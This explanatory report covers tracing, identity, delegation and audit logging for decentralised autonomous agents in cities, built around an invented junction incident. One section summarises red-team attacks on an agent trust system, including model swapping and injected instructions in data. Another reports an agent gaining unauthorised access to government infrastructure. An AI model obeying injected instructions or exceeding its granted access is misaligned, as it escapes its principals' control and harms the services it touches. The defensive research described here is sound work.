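# Tracing and overseeing decentralised autonomous agents in smart cities and other autonomous systems

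## Why actions by many independent agents are hard to trace

Tracing autonomous agents means finding out, after an event, which machine or program did what, on whose authority and with what effect. Overseeing them means making sure people can step in while they run. Both have become harder as more systems in public space act without a person directing them, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones, controllers that retime traffic signals, software that trades electricity, and programs that handle enquiries or place orders. Different organisations run these systems, but the systems affect one another because they share streets, power grids and data feeds. Several of them may jointly cause a single problem, such as a blocked road or a wrong bill.

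An *agent* is a system that observes, decides and acts without step-by-step human instruction. It may be a vehicle, a roadside controller or a program that runs on a large language model. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Agents are *decentralised* when no single party controls, or can even see, all the agents that affect one another. *Traceability* is the ability to follow an outcome back through the actions, inputs and authorisations that led to it. An *audit trail* is a set of records that lets someone other than the record-keeper reconstruct and check events. *Oversight* is people's ability to watch agents, intervene and stop them during operation. *Accountability* also requires an identified party to explain what happened, and others to be able to make that party bear the consequences. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) stress in *Towards an accountable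 Internet of Things* that someone has to settle who owes the explanation, and to whom.

A complete audit trail does not always show who is accountable for an agent's actions. Suppose that a city's traffic department, its maintenance contractor and the local electricity company all send commands to a signal controller through one shared account, and an agent using that account closes the wrong street. The controller's log records the command, the time, the account and every light that changed, but because the three organisations share the account, investigators cannot tell which of them is accountable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats this as a distinct failure, in which investigators have found the agent at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable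 principal. The same failure occurs when an agent serves several principals and nobody logs which one each task was for. Reid and colleagues think managers can already close such gaps within a single organisation by using mature identity standards.

### What is in use and what is still a plan

Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left some of them stopped in the streets. Companies such as Wing and Zipline deliver goods by drone in some American suburbs. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that Los Angeles and New York use AI to adjust traffic signals. Tesla's Autobidder places electricity market bids for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia without a person approving each one.

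Software in public services is more varied, and the labels tend to overstate what the systems do. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a machine-learning model to produce risk scores for child welfare screening. Santoro counts it among the tools to which governments have in effect delegated authority, but the scores support screening decisions, so the model is not an agent that acts. The term "city brain" is even looser. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Prospering on an urban planet* describes Alibaba's City Brain as a computer-vision system for traffic flow and traffic planning. Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance in real-world "city brain" project* uses the name for platforms whose language models generate visions of a city's future for policymakers to draw on. Finding out what either kind of system can do to a street requires checking the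 particular installation.

What hardly exists yet is the fully joined-up city, in which agents from many departments and companies negotiate with each other by design. Santoro says that public administration has not fully adopted the integrated platforms now common in business software. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely built systems of explicitly connected ones. (They had spoken to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, so this is weak evidence about transport or power companies.)

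Agents that nobody has connected still affect each other through whatever medium they share, such as a market, a file system or a network. Reid and colleagues call this substrate coupling. On a road, for example, if one car stops and another vehicle has to wait, neither has sent the other a message, so there is no message to log.

### The junction case

The following incident and its figures are invented. During a power cut in part of a city, an ambulance service's agent requests a clear route from the city's signal controller, which publishes a street closure. A navigation company's agent still routes a robotaxi down the closed street. The robotaxi stops at a junction and requests remote assistance from staff who answer questions from self-driving vehicles or give them guidance. The help comes late, and the car blocks the ambulance for six minutes, although the fleet operator had a duty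 to clear the junction within two.

Each of the four organisations whose agents were involved can give a true account that covers only its own part. The ambulance service requested a route correctly. The city published the closure. The navigation company might reply that the notice arrived after its agent had sent the route, or that its software treated "closed" as advice to avoid the street where possible. Reid and colleagues point out that such mismatches can occur even when two organisations exchange data in a fixed format, because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side. The fleet operator can say that the car was being cautious when it stopped, and that a power cut across half a city produced more calls for help than its staff could take.

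The four accounts could all be true. To test them, an investigator would need to know whether the closure went out before the route did, whether the navigation agent ever received it, when the call for assistance reached a person, and what that person was doing at the time. Those facts are in the logs of different organisations, each of which keeps its logs for its own purposes and timestamps them with its own clock.

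Norval and colleagues describe the general difficulty in networks of connected devices. As data passes from one organisation's system to the next, people lose track of why an action occurred, where the information behind it came from and, in some cases, which organisations took part. A faulty sensor can cause disruption far away and much later, with no obvious link between the two. Similarly, the ambulance crew can see a stationary car and perhaps the operator's name on the door, but they can't see that a navigation company was involved.

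Norval and colleagues do not think opening up the code is the main solution. Even a crude record, showing that one organisation used a second one's service and passed the result to a third, helps an investigator decide where to look next. In the junction case, such a record would show that the navigation company was involved.

### What an organisation loses as agents cross its boundary

How much of this problem can be fixed depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

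Under *singular* governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their permissions, can impose one log format, and can stop any of them. Tracing an outcome may still be laborious because the information needed to explain it is scattered across many agents, but no outsider obstructs the work.

In a *federated* setting, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation governs its own agents, but it cannot inspect another member's agent, switch it off, or test the whole system alone. Nor can it withdraw a commitment by itself once another party has acted on it. Each member's logs also stay separate unless the members have built a way to join them. Agreements between members can restore much of this oversight. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic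 control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a common framework. For agents, the equivalent would include shared identities, a log that every member can check and a duty to report incidents.

In an *open* setting, no agreement binds all the participants, and nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, make all owners keep records or order a shutdown of the whole population. An agent that cheats can return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Groups of participants can voluntarily adopt common standards, and Reid and colleagues place some hope in this, but the standards cover only those who join. An organisation controls little beyond its own agents. It can restrict what they do, treat every counterpart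 as untrustworthy, or not take part.

An organisation may also be wrong about which setting it is in. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent to use it, the company's system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

Reid and colleagues' framework is about agents that run on language models. They mention self-driving cars as a different kind of agent and say only that the framework may generalise to other kinds. Applying it to vehicles and signal controllers is therefore an extension of their work. Some parts clearly should not be carried over, such as their account of models that misread each other's free-form text or drift into agreement with one another. The part about organisational boundaries does seem to apply, because it concerns who holds the logs and who can give orders, and those questions are the same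 for a car as for a chatbot.

Streets differ from the internet in two ways that matter here, though. An organisation can decline to let its software deal with strangers, whereas an ambulance cannot decline to deal with the car in front of it. On the other hand, public roads come with traffic law, number plates and operating permits, so strangers on a road are rarely as anonymous as strangers online. The junction case ends up with a mixture of settings, on assumptions as invented as the rest of it:

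| Agents that interact | What they have in common | Nearest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi and the fleet operator's assistance system | One company runs both | Singular |
| Ambulance agent and signal controller | An agreement between two public services | Federated |
| Navigation agent and robotaxi | A supply contract | Federated |
| Signal controller and navigation agent | A public feed of closures, which the company may use or ignore | Open |
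| Robotaxi and ambulance | Traffic law and the operator's duty to clear junctions | Between federated and open |

The weakest common rule determines the setting, so the contract between the navigation company and the fleet operator does not change it. The trail is most likely to break at the closure feed, because the city has no right to ask what data the navigation company's agent received or what it did with that data.

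### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even an investigator who obtains every log may not be able to tell whom to hold responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, gave the standard explanation in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Groups and companies build computer systems, so when a system does harm, there may be no individual whose decision accounts for it. This is the problem of "many hands". One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a combination of software faults, missing safeguards and poor handling of the early reports. Nissenbaum worried that people would come to accept harm from computers as nobody's fault, a conclusion she did not draw herself. She argued for clear standards of care and for strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody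 proves negligence.

Daniele Chiffi and Stefano Moroni, in the journal *AI and Society*, widen the phrase to many hands, many things and many tasks. In the junction case, the hands include the engineers who wrote the routing software and the manager who set the staffing of the assistance desk. The things include the car, the controller, the closure feed and the dead traffic lights. The tasks are divided between organisations. One publishes closures, another plans routes and another clears stopped cars, but checking that a closure has reached the cars may not be assigned to anyone.

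Better records help with only some of these problems. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the chain of events has missing pieces. In the second, the chain is fully on record but the decisive step is hard to pick out. In the third, *diffuse causation*, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They say that only the participating agents taken together can count as the cause of a diffuse harm. If every party at the junction acted sensibly in its own judgement, a perfect log would show those sensible actions but no decisive step.

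In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for some actions of machines that learn. In his view, it is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts by, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and neither meets this condition. The machine itself cannot be blamed either.

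The strength of this argument depends on what a person must be able to predict. Any fleet operator could foresee that a power cut would strand cars and that they would all call for help at once, even if none could have foreseen that this car would stop at this junction in front of this ambulance. That is enough to make someone answerable for how many staff were available to take the calls, whatever the car had learned. The law has also long held employers liable for what their employees do, whether or not the employer could have predicted the particular act.

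This is roughly the reply of those who blame such gaps on poor institutional design. Santoro illustrates it with a hypothetical city that buys a single platform for traffic, energy, policing and budgets, then authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment drifts towards districts that already do well. Police patrols go where recorded incidents are high, which produces more recorded incidents. No official can fully explain how the platform traded one goal against another, even though it is working as designed. Identifiable people approved the update without deciding which trade-offs they were prepared to defend, although the result looks like a clear case of Matthias's gap. Because the city is hypothetical, the example can't show how often this happens, but it places the mistake at a point where somebody could have acted differently.

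Santoro disputes the belief that a human reviewer keeps a system accountable, because that reviewer often appears only at the end of the chain and approves outputs whose assumptions he or she cannot see. A city could formally close the accountability gap by making the reviewer answer for everything, but it would then be blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm. Responsibility has to go to a party that can do something about the harm. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability beforehand to system owners and other fixed roles, so that it need not wait until someone has identified a decisive act.

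Matthias may still be right about moral blame in some cases, but accountability requires only a party that has to explain and can be made to pay. Where one organisation governs the agents, or several have agreed on rules, the lack of such a party is mostly the result of neglected design. This is harder to say of an open setting, where nobody has the authority to design the system.

At the junction, the fleet operator is responsible for the delay beyond the two minutes (an invented figure), whatever the navigation company did, because the operator's job was to clear the car and it chose how many assistants to have on duty. The navigation company's responsibility is much less certain because nobody had given it a duty to read the closure feed. Even the operator's duty does little to help the ambulance crew, or an investigator a month later, unless they can find out whose car it was.

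## Tying each agent to someone who must answer for it

From the number plate, an investigator could find out which company owned the robotaxi at the junction. The plate would not help with the other links: which software was driving, who authorised the trip, who asked the navigation company for a route, and who had to clear the car away. Unless the organisations fix those links before the car goes into service, the investigator has to rely on the parties under investigation to supply them. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, gives an example from software. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The agency learned of this in September, from OpenAI. (McMullen runs a company that sells controls for agents.)

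### Before deployment

Assigning responsibility for each agent starts with a list of agents, and many organisations don't have a current one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey of IT and security staff, found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% had records that lagged behind, and 32% planned to build a registry within a year. A city's list should also include agents that came with something it bought, such as a maintenance program that the signal supplier runs remotely.

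Each agent on the list then needs someone to answer for it. The organisation bears the consequences, but a person in a named post should approve what the agent may do and be able to explain it later. Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) describes "fragmented ownership" because responsibility sits with security teams (39%), IT (32%) or AI groups (13%). Fragmented ownership does harm when each department in a company thinks another is responsible, but these figures may only mean that different companies give the job to different departments, which is harmless.

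Next comes the duty register, a list of what each party and agent must do and by when. Without one, people have to decide after the harm what everybody ought to have done. A short register for the junction might look like this (the posts, duties and time limits are invented):

| Who answers | Agent | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance control-room manager | Route-request agent | Cancel the request once the ambulance has passed | 30 seconds |
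| City's head of traffic signals | Signal controller | Publish a closure after accepting a request | 10 seconds |
| Fleet operator's head of operations | Robotaxi and assistance system | Clear a stopped car from a junction | 2 minutes |
| Nobody | Navigation agent | Check the closure feed before sending a route | None |

If the parties had written this table beforehand, they would have seen that no one was responsible for the last duty. The city could not have assigned it, because it has no agreement with the navigation company, but the fleet operator could have put it in the supply contract.

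After that, the organisation gives each agent an identity, limits what it may do and for how long, and makes sure someone can withdraw its permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that list what the agent may do, expire after a set time, and cannot pass from one agent to another.

### An identity for each running instance

A fleet may run the same driving software in a thousand cars. If the identity names only the software, a complaint about a blocked ambulance leads to the developer but not to the car responsible, and withdrawing that identity stops all thousand cars. The identity therefore has to refer to a running instance, such as one car or one copy of a program working on a particular task.

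Such an identity usually uses a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate, signed by a body called a certificate authority, states that a particular public key belongs to a particular agent.

An instance can change while its keys stay the same. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, secretly replaced the language model inside an agent. Checks on keys and certificates did not stop the replacement in any trial, because both were still valid. The identity record therefore has to include the model, tools and instructions that the owner approved, and the owner has to renew it when any of them changes. For a robotaxi, the record would include the versions of the driving software and the map.

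Delivery drones and most other drones already have to carry an identity. Under the American Remote ID rule, a drone with the function built in broadcasts a message by radio about once a second from take-off to shutdown. It contains a serial number or a temporary session number, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of the control station, the time, and whether there is an emergency. Owners of older drones can add a module that sends the take-off point in place of the control station's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message, but only the Federal Aviation Administration and those it authorises, such as the police, can look up the registered owner. (The session number hides the serial number from bystanders. Connected cars change their certificates for a similar reason.)

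The broadcast does not include the customer, the purpose of the flight, the software in control or the authority under which the drone flies. The rule also does not require a signature that would let a receiver detect a forged message. A similar broadcast from the robotaxi would have given the ambulance crew a car number within seconds, and perhaps a way to reach the right desk, but would not have identified the navigation company.

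### What a chain of grants contains

Most websites already have a way to let one program act for a person. A calendar app can read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password, because the airline accepts a limited grant under a standard called OAuth 2.0. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, lets a trusted provider confirm who the person is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both to agents. The user logs in with the provider, registers the agent there and signs a grant. The agent then presents three tokens, which are small signed files, to any service it wants to use:

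- The user's ID token identifies the person, and the provider signs it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities and limits, so that a service does not hand a text-only agent a case that depends on a video.
- The delegation token connects the two. The user signs it, and it contains fingerprints of the other tokens, the permissions, an expiry time and an address where the service can check whether the user has withdrawn the grant.

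The service checks the signatures, confirms that the fingerprints match and the grant is still valid, and compares the request with the permissions. South and colleagues want those permissions to be machine-readable lists of resources, because a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. A language model may translate the user's plain words into such a list, but the user should approve the result. For the same reason, a robotaxi's operator can enforce the rule "may request routes only from this supplier" but not "be considerate near ambulances".

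This works when a person authorises one agent directly. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that it fails once that agent passes work to others, because an agent three steps along can do damage that nobody can trace to a responsible person. OAuth has an extension for recording a sequence of agents, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that recording it does not reduce the permissions at each step.

*AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol in which each agent adds a signed block to the grant it received. Its worked example begins with a person who wants a topic researched.

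1. The person's system signs the first block, which allows searching and email, sets a budget of 500 cents, permits at most three levels of delegation and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The first agent passes the search to a specialist agent run by another organisation. It adds a block that names both agents, drops the email permission, cuts the budget to 100 cents and gives the purpose, which is research on climate policy trends. It signs this block with its own key.
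3. The specialist presents the whole token to the search tool. The checks cover each signature, the expiry time and the depth, whether someone has stated a purpose, and whether the second block stays within the permissions and budget of the first.

A specialist that tried to send an email would fail the check even though its identity was genuine. *HDP* (2026) proposes a similar record, which a recipient can check with only the issuer's public key and the number of the current session.

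Schemes like these ensure that an agent cannot pass on more authority than it received, but the original grant may still have been too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a language model may select the scope of that grant. The purpose field offers even less assurance, since the receiver can check that someone filled it in but not that it is true.

### Testing the checks against attacks

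Nguyen and Husain's ATI is useful here because they attacked it and counted the attacks that succeeded. In ATI, each organisation runs its own certificate authority and shares only public keys with its partners. An organisation receiving a partner's request checks that the signature matches the sender's identity, and that the certificate is in date, has not been revoked and comes from an authority vouching only for its own organisation. It then checks that the agent runs its approved model, tools and instructions. Finally, it applies fixed rules to every database read and write, and records whatever it allows in a signed log.

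Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents did university office work, and used two of them for the attacks. They ran each of 14 kinds of attack 75 times, using five language models, five wordings and three repetitions. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. With no checks, 43% of the attacks failed, mostly because the agent's own model refused. With all the checks on, 84% failed. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which would hardly matter even to a car requesting a route.

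Results varied widely around the average. The checks stopped every outsider without credentials, up from 20%, and every swapped model, up from none. When one organisation told another to alter its own records without permission, the rules on database writes raised the share stopped from 16% to 71%. Malicious instructions hidden in data succeeded about half the time with or without the checks. The checks also could not stop a request that combined private data from two offices, because it looked the same as legitimate work.

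The headline figure warrants caution. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some results from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. All eight organisations ran inside one program on one computer, so a single monitor could observe every step. The simulation therefore needed no delegation tokens, and its log does not record who delegated to whom. Their released software lets a receiver check what the *calling* agent is running, which they present as a new feature, but the simulation they measured checked the agent that received the request. The experiment is decent evidence for checking identities and approved software, but it provides no evidence about long delegation chains.

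### Withdrawing authority

If a dispatch system loses its authority, the cars and programs that derive theirs from it should lose it too. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) therefore calls for revocation to cascade down the chain. But one agent may hold authority from several sources, so the cascade must leave in place any authority that came from elsewhere.

Suppose that the fleet operator and the city both authorise the same map-checking agent. If one withdraws its authorisation, the agent should keep working for the other. If both withdraw at once, it must stop. A system that evaluated each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would leave the agent running, because each withdrawal on its own leaves one valid path of authorisation. *VERA* (2026) requires the system to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. It also requires revocation to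 specify the link being withdrawn, spare agents that still have another valid path, and reach agents in other organisations that no longer have one.

Short expiry times reduce the dependence on withdrawal messages, since a 30-minute grant lapses even if the message withdrawing it never arrives. Vehicles need an exception, because a robotaxi that lost all authority in the middle of a junction would block it. Its grant should still let it move to a safe stopping place after withdrawal.

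### Who keeps the register of identities

The simplest arrangement is a central registry. McMullen describes a "control tower" in the United Arab Emirates that every federal agent must connect to and that logs the agents' actions and reasoning. This lets investigators check records and officials intervene from one place. However, a central registry requires an authority that can compel everyone to join, and an outage or break-in at the centre affects every agent at once.

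In a federation of certificate authorities, such as ATI, each organisation vouches for its own agents. An intruder who takes over the navigation company's authority can create fake navigation agents but not fake ambulance agents. However, each partner keeps its own list of revoked identities, so a partner whose list is out of date will keep accepting an agent that others now reject.

On-chain registries are meant for agents whose owners have no agreement with each other. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), each registration creates a token on the chain that links to a file stored elsewhere. The entry is public and hard to alter, but the file with the details may change or disappear. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises two studies of early use, which found that many registrations were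 placeholders and that few agents showed much evidence of activity. A blockchain account also may not lead to any person or company that a court could reach.

The federated arrangement looks best for a city. Its public services and licensed fleets already have legal identities and agreements, so the city only has to publish which authorities it accepts. A blockchain adds little where an operating permit already identifies the company. The navigation company remains a problem under either arrangement, because it needs no permit to send a car a route.

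### What official bodies have settled

Official work is still mostly at the stage of asking questions. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the American standards institute NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk announced for 10 November, counts more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which replaces the paper's "AI".) The paper is about agents within an enterprise, so even a finished guide might not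 cover cars and signal controllers that interact on a street.

Engineers have meanwhile made many proposals. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) alone cites four Internet-Drafts on agent certificates, grants, receipts and identities. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit, and none of the four is a standard yet.

### Where the link breaks

Shared accounts, which hide who gave a command, are still common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security company Aembit paid for. In it, 43% of organisations said they used shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity.

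When one agent starts another, it can also become unclear which of them did what. If the navigation agent launches a helper to compare three routes and shares its key with it, the helper's actions are logged as the navigation agent's. The helper may exist for only two seconds and leave no record of its own. To prevent this, the parent agent has to give each helper a separate identity, with narrower permissions that expire when the task ends.

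A thief with a stolen key can produce signatures that look genuine. ATI would not recognise that a private key had been stolen. Its "stolen certificate" test used a certificate from an unknown authority, which is much easier to reject. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers what happens if only the receiving party signs a delegation. Someone who steals that party's key can then claim that another organisation gave it a task. Requiring both parties to sign prevents this unless the thief has both keys. Many agents have no key and instead carry a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends tokens that work only together with a key held by the rightful owner.

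A chain can also fail when every identity in it is valid. The car may prove its identity to the dispatch system, and the fleet operator to the navigation company. But if nothing links a particular route request to a particular trip, an investigator cannot trace the route to the person who authorised the journey.

It is hard to know how common these failures are. The most quoted figure, in Strata Identity's wording, is that 28% of organisations can trace what their agents do to a human sponsor in all environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which ran the survey, says that 28% can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system", which is an easier test to pass. If the Alliance's wording is the accurate one, the share that can trace actions to a human may be lower than 28%. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata, which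 sells identity systems for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, though the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Respondents judged their own organisations, and nobody tested whether they could trace an action. The survey makes it plausible that most companies have a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is among transport operators or cities.

### The robotaxi's delegation record

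For the junction case, the fleet operator could have kept a record like this one, in which every name and figure is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Running instance | Car 417 on trip 88213, with its private key in the car's own hardware |
| Approved software | Driving system 9.2, March map |
| Who answers | Fleet operator, through its head of operations |
| Grant 1: operator to dispatch system | Run trips in the city until midnight; up to two further levels of delegation |
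| Grant 2: dispatch system to car 417 | Complete this trip within 45 minutes; request routes and remote assistance |
| Grant 3: car 417 to navigation agent | Supply routes for this trip only; no further delegation |
| Withdrawal | The operator's duty desk; the car may then move only to a safe stopping place |
| Duties | Clear a stopped car from a junction within two minutes |

Both parties sign each grant, and each grant includes the fingerprint of the one before. An investigator can then start from the car and find the navigation company the same day, or start from the route and work back to the operator's head of operations. Because both signed, neither party can deny that the operator requested the job and the navigation company accepted it.

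The city's closure does not appear in the record, because the city gave the navigation agent no authority and did not ask it to do anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the path that authority takes from the path that information takes, and the closure notice belongs to the information path. To find out whether the notice reached the navigation agent, the investigator needs records of what that agent received.

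## What an audit trail has to record

If the navigation company did not log what its agent received and how the agent used it, probably nobody can reconstruct that information a month later. The people who design a log therefore have to anticipate an investigator's questions when they decide what to record.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Agents* that any rule a computer can check depends on certain facts. If one of those facts is missing from every relevant entry, the log can't show whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if the fleet operator required its staff to open an urgent call for assistance within 30 seconds (an invented limit), a log with only the times of the call and the reply would not show whether they did. A slow reply could mean that nobody opened the call promptly, or that the person who opened it needed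 time to decide. The log would also have to record when someone opened the call.

### The fields and the reasons for them

Designers can derive the fields by taking each duty in the duty register, and each question an investigator is likely to ask, and listing the facts that would settle it. For vehicles, signal controllers and software agents, this produces roughly the following list:

| Question | What to record | Reason |
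|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The running instance, its principal, and the trip or task | A software name may cover a thousand cars, and a trip number gathers the entries that belong together |
| Under what authority? | The grant in force, with its limits and expiry time | Separates an agent that exceeded its authority from one that had been given too much |
| On which inputs? | Each outside message, with its source, version and time of arrival | Shows whether the closure reached the navigation agent before it chose the route |
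| With which software? | Versions of the program, model, map and settings | An update can change behaviour overnight, and a replay needs the same versions |
| Under which rules? | The rule applied, its version and the result of the check | Shows whether the agent treated "closed" as a ban or as advice |
| What did it order? | The command, its target and its values | Shows what the agent was trying to do |
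| What physically happened? | A sensor measurement of the result | A device can fail to carry out a command |
| Who was told? | Recipients, time of sending, and any acknowledgement | Sending a notice does not prove that anyone received it |
| Which person was involved? | Who was asked, when they opened the request, what they saw and what they decided | Separates a slow decision from an understaffed desk |
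| What should have happened? | The duty, its deadline, and whether the deadline passed | A failure to act otherwise leaves no entry |
| When was it? | The time, and how accurate the clock was | Investigators have to put events from several machines in order |
| Who wrote the entry? | The recording component, and any period when it was not working | An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out |

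Inputs are the hardest of these to record properly, because an agent may take in far more than anyone can store, and because the important input may be one that never arrived. The navigation agent could deal with both problems by logging one short line with the closure feed's version number each time it checked the feed, even if nothing had changed. An investigator could then tell which closures the agent had received when it chose the route. Without that line, the investigator couldn't tell whether the city sent a notice late, the agent never fetched it, or the agent fetched it and disregarded it.

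No list of events to log stays complete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on AI logging, says in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that this can change as the system interacts with other AI systems. The draft therefore tells organisations to choose events according to risk. In a city, that would mean reviewing the list whenever a new kind of agent starts to use the streets.

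### Commands and their physical effects

An audit trail has to record commands separately from their observed effects. Suppose a signal controller orders a green light for an ambulance during a power cut. If the controller has a battery, it may keep working while the lamps are dark, and its log would then contain a correct command that changed nothing on the street. A technician can also switch the lights by hand when no agent has given an order. An entry such as "signal turned green" is useless in both situations, because the reader can't tell whether it records an observation of the light or only a command.

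An audit trail needs separate entries for the command an agent gave and for whether it was carried out, and the second entry should come from a source other than that agent. For a traffic signal, the source could be a sensor that measures the current through the lamp. For a car, the second entry would be wheel speed and position, stored next to the braking command.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose the same separation for internet services. A service that carries out a request should log the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. If only the traveller's own agent kept a log,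 nobody could show which of the three had changed the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design does not help when a service refuses to record what happened.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a common log format in which agents write one entry before an action and another after it. For systems that European law classes as high-risk, the draft requires the earlier entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. This entry shows that a check came before the action, whereas a single entry written afterwards could describe a check that never took place.

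In the earlier entry, the outcome "success" means that the agent had permission to go ahead, but in the later one it means that the action finished as intended. Someone who searches a log for successful actions will get permissions mixed in with results unless they also filter by phase. Even the later entry records only what the software detected, so the controller could log "success" because the lamp unit accepted its message, even if the lamp stayed dark.

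### Failures to act

Most of the failures at the junction were omissions, which a log of actions does not record. Nobody cleared the car in time, and the navigation agent may not have read the closure.

The *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and also counts an expected change that fails to occur. A computer can log a missing change only if someone has specified what should happen and by when, so the duty register has to be available to machines as well as to lawyers and managers. Suppose the register sets a two-minute limit for stops at a junction. When car 417 stops at one, its assistance system can look up the limit, start a timer and write an entry if the car is still there when the time runs out. The entry should name the post that had the duty.

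Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the idea to human oversight. They want an identifiable entry whenever an agent should have referred an action to a person but went ahead alone. This too depends on a written rule about when the agent should ask.

A missing log entry is ambiguous even when the duty is clear. If there is no entry for a person opening the call, either nobody opened it or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem for their own measures and suggest that systems might mark the start and end of every phase. A regular signal that the recorder is working would also help, because an investigator could then treat a missing entry as some evidence that nobody opened the call.

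Neither technique detects that a duty, such as checking the closure feed, was never assigned to anyone. The city could log that the company never acknowledged the notice, but that wouldn't stand out if the company never acknowledges any notices.

### What vehicle and robot recorders keep

The *event data recorder* in most new cars is the oldest existing scheme. When the car detects a crash, it saves a few seconds of data, including speed, accelerator and brake use, the force of the impact, seat belts and airbags. American rules long set the period before impact at five seconds, and the road safety regulator decided in December 2024 to extend it to 20. These recorders capture physical effects well, but they would have saved nothing at the junction because the robotaxi stopped gently and hit nobody.

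Automated driving made it necessary to record whether the person or the car was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane and distance by themselves in some conditions. It requires a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which logs when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a fallback stop, fails severely, or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The log works well for establishing who was driving, but that is much less in doubt in a robotaxi without a driver. It also has no fields for the route, the company that supplied the route, or the conversation with remote assistance.

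The UN's vehicle forum later adopted a wider rule, Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system and that manufacturers must monitor and report on performance in service. Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it takes effect, so this one is probably not yet in force. The United States took part in the talks but does not apply UN regulations.

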